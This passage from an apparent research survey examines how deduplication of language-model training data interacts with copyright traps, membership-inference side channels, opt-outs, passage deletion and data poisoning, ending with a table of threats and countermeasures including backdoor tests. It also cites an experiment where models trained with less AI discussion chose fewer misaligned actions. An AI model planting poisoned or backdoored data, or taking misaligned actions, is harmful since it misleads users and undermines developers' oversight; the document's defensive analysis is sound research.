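Deduplication that leaves a single copy would make the trap almost useless, but slightly varying the copies lowers the AUC by only 0.03. This fits the team's later finding that altered copies contribute to memorization. An AUC of 0.87 does not prove that a model trained on a particular trap, because an unused trap would score higher than a used one 13% of the time. To run the test, the owner also needs the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

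In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoid the second problem by planting an invented fact, for example that a dish called Heritage Pie comes from Argentina. The owner can later ask a chatbot about the dish. In their tests, one pass of exact matching removed about half of the identical passages planted for comparison, and a near-duplicate search missed them because they were short parts of longer documents. Differently worded documents about the invented dish passed both checks. Models memorized varied wording somewhat less well than identical text, but the difference became small when there were many documents.

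Deduplication software cannot distinguish a copyright owner's trap from an attacker's text. If developers get better at finding altered copies to stop poisoning, they will also disable more traps. When a trap consists of invented facts, a model may also repeat them to people who don't know that the copyright owner made them up.

### What deduplication can reveal

Deduplication makes the survival of one text depend on the presence of another. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider can use this dependence to learn what a training set contained.

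The test used a model that sorts images into categories. The attacker adds a copy of a target image with the wrong label. If the target is already in the data and the software deletes every copy of a duplicated image, the mislabeled copy is deleted too. If the target is absent, the copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. The attacker can therefore tell whether the target was in the data by checking whether the model learned the planted copy, which is easier to detect than an ordinary image.

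With one in 10,000 absent images wrongly flagged, this attack identified 98% of the images that had been in the data, while a standard membership test identified about 3%. When the software kept only one copy of each exact duplicate, as text pipelines commonly do, the attack identified 41%, partly because the mislabeled copy was sometimes the one kept. When the software also kept only one image from each set of near-duplicates, an attack using eight altered copies identified 90%.

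These figures don't apply directly to language models. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an attack on text in which someone knows all of a form except one answer, such as a medical condition, and tries to infer it. They give no success rate. On the web, an attacker also can't be sure that a crawler will save the planted copy or that other filters will let it through. The risk is more serious when a developer collects data directly from users, because a user can submit a chosen text.

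The finding also complicates Kandpal and colleagues' advice to deduplicate before training with differential privacy. Adding one record can make the software delete others, so one person's data can change more of the training set than the privacy calculation allows for, and the usual mathematical guarantee no longer holds. Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to deduplicate, because they consider the privacy risks of leaving duplicates in the data much greater.

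### When a copy replaces the original

Deduplication may also discard an original and keep an altered copy, and a random choice favors whichever version has more copies.

Ranking the versions of a text makes the choice of which to keep less arbitrary. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's software removes the lower-ranked document of a matching pair, based on source priorities, document quality and fixed rules for ties. Source priorities protect an original on a site the developer trusts, but they may not protect a small newspaper's story when an altered version appears on a better-known site.

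Quality scores offer less protection because an altered copy can be as well written as the original. Zhang and colleagues found that the quality classifier from DataComp-LM accepted 42.6% of the error-filled text from one poisoning tool, but 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl. Much of the tool's text looks like technical documentation, which may explain its high scores.

Some developers delete every member of a cluster instead of keeping one. This prevents an altered copy from replacing the original, but anyone who republishes a text may cause its removal. It would be safer to compare the versions before deleting any, and to set aside clusters whose members disagree about names, numbers or whether something happened. Developers would have to do this during deduplication, because the cluster sizes that Penedo and colleagues record don't show whether the discarded versions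 disagreed with the one kept.

### Blocked sites and opt-outs

Many site owners want to keep their text out of training data. Zhang and colleagues note that more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. They also cite a finding that more than 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4 became fully off-limits to these crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

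A block applies to one address, but the same text may exist at many others. Suppose a publisher's story also appears on 30 sites that allow crawling. Without deduplication, blocking the publisher's site reduces the number of copies from 31 to 30. With deduplication across the whole corpus, one copy remains whether or not the publisher blocks the crawler, because the software can keep a copy from another site. Such copies are common enough that *Olmo 3* gives documents copied across several domains, with different headers or footers, as its example of what near-duplicate removal should catch. Excluding Wikipedia's own domain did not keep its articles out of FalconRW's training data, because other sites had copies of them.

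A crawler that honors a new opt-out request will stop visiting the site, but pages it saved earlier remain in old snapshots unless someone deletes them. The American publishers who told Common Crawl in 2026 to stop crawling their sites therefore also asked it to delete its archive of their pages.

The order of the steps matters too. If a developer deduplicates before applying the blocklist, the blocklist removes the story only if the surviving copy is the publisher's. If the developer keeps one of 31 copies at random, the chance of that is about 3%.

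Deduplication could help more if developers applied an opt-out to the whole duplicate cluster, so that a request from one site removed every copy the software had linked to that site's version. This would still miss rewrites and excerpts, and it could remove text that the requester doesn't own. A newspaper that opts out may have printed an agency story that the agency is willing to license, and a scraper site could opt out of articles it took from others. The developer would need evidence of who owns the text, which a web crawl doesn't record.

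### Deleting a passage

A model may still produce a passage even after every exact copy is removed from its training data. To test this, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They collected 50-token passages that each model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens, including 175,813 for the largest model. They then deleted every occurrence of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

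The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers searched the original data for a random selection of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one. Under the strictest filter, which also removed text that shared even a five-token sequence with a deleted passage, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the passages the models could still complete were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that exact text.

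The 40% is a share of passages that a model had already memorized, so it doesn't apply to an average web page. Such passages often have many copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, found that many of the memorized passages were software licenses and other boilerplate. A private letter that exists on one page would be much easier to remove than a widely quoted speech or a syndicated article.

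The strictest filter is also impractical for most requests. Five-token sequences such as "at the end of the" occur in countless documents, and deleting the text around each one would damage many of them. A near-duplicate search with human review would remove less unrelated text, but people would have to decide which matches repeat the passage.

Incomplete deletion also makes disputes about training data harder to settle. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describes a hypothetical author who gets access to a developer's data after a model reproduces his article. An exact search might find nothing, even though the model learned the text from altered copies. The paper also shows that someone could cause this deliberately by training a model on altered versions that share no long run of tokens with the original. A developer can therefore truthfully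 report that a passage is not in the corpus while the model still reproduces it.

A developer could instead stop a finished model from printing passages that match its training data. Debenedetti and colleagues found that such a filter also leaks information, because blocking a passage reveals that it was in the data.

Removing a whole subject requires a filter that judges what each document is about. Such a filter can catch paraphrases that MinHash would miss. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, a model trained without most discussion of AI chose fewer misaligned actions, which is evidence that filtering pretraining data for safety can change a model's behavior. But adding documents about well-behaved AI had a larger effect. Subject filters remove corrections and criticism along with the unwanted text.

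### Threats and measures

The last column of the table lists measures that researchers have proposed or that follow from the weaknesses described above. Few have been fully tested in pretraining.

| Threat | What deduplication reduces | What it misses | Other measure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text planted on many sites | Identical and lightly edited copies, most of all when the search covers the whole corpus | Copies in separately processed snapshots or parts | Search across all snapshots; limits on text from unknown sources |
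| Many different texts planted for one purpose | Very little | Texts with the same purpose but different wording | Checks on sources; tests for backdoors; monitoring of the deployed model's actions |
| Text planted in comments on other people's pages | Long passages that repeat exactly, if the developer searches for them | Short comments on otherwise different pages | Separate handling of comments; moderation by site owners |
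| An altered copy that replaces the original | Nothing; deduplication creates this risk | Disagreements between versions in a cluster | Source rankings; comparison of versions before deletion |
| An outsider who tests whether a record was in the data | The model's memory of repeated records | Information revealed by which copies disappear | Privacy calculations that include deduplication; control over who can add data |
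| A blocked or opted-out text with copies elsewhere | The number of times a model trains on the text | The copy that survives from another site; rewrites | Opt-outs that cover whole clusters, with proof of ownership |
| A deleted passage that the model still completes | Exact copies and close matches | Altered copies and excerpts | Near-duplicate search with human review; tests of the retrained model |
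| A harmful subject spread over many texts | Repeated pages on the subject | Every distinct text about it | Filters that judge content; added text that shows the desired behavior |
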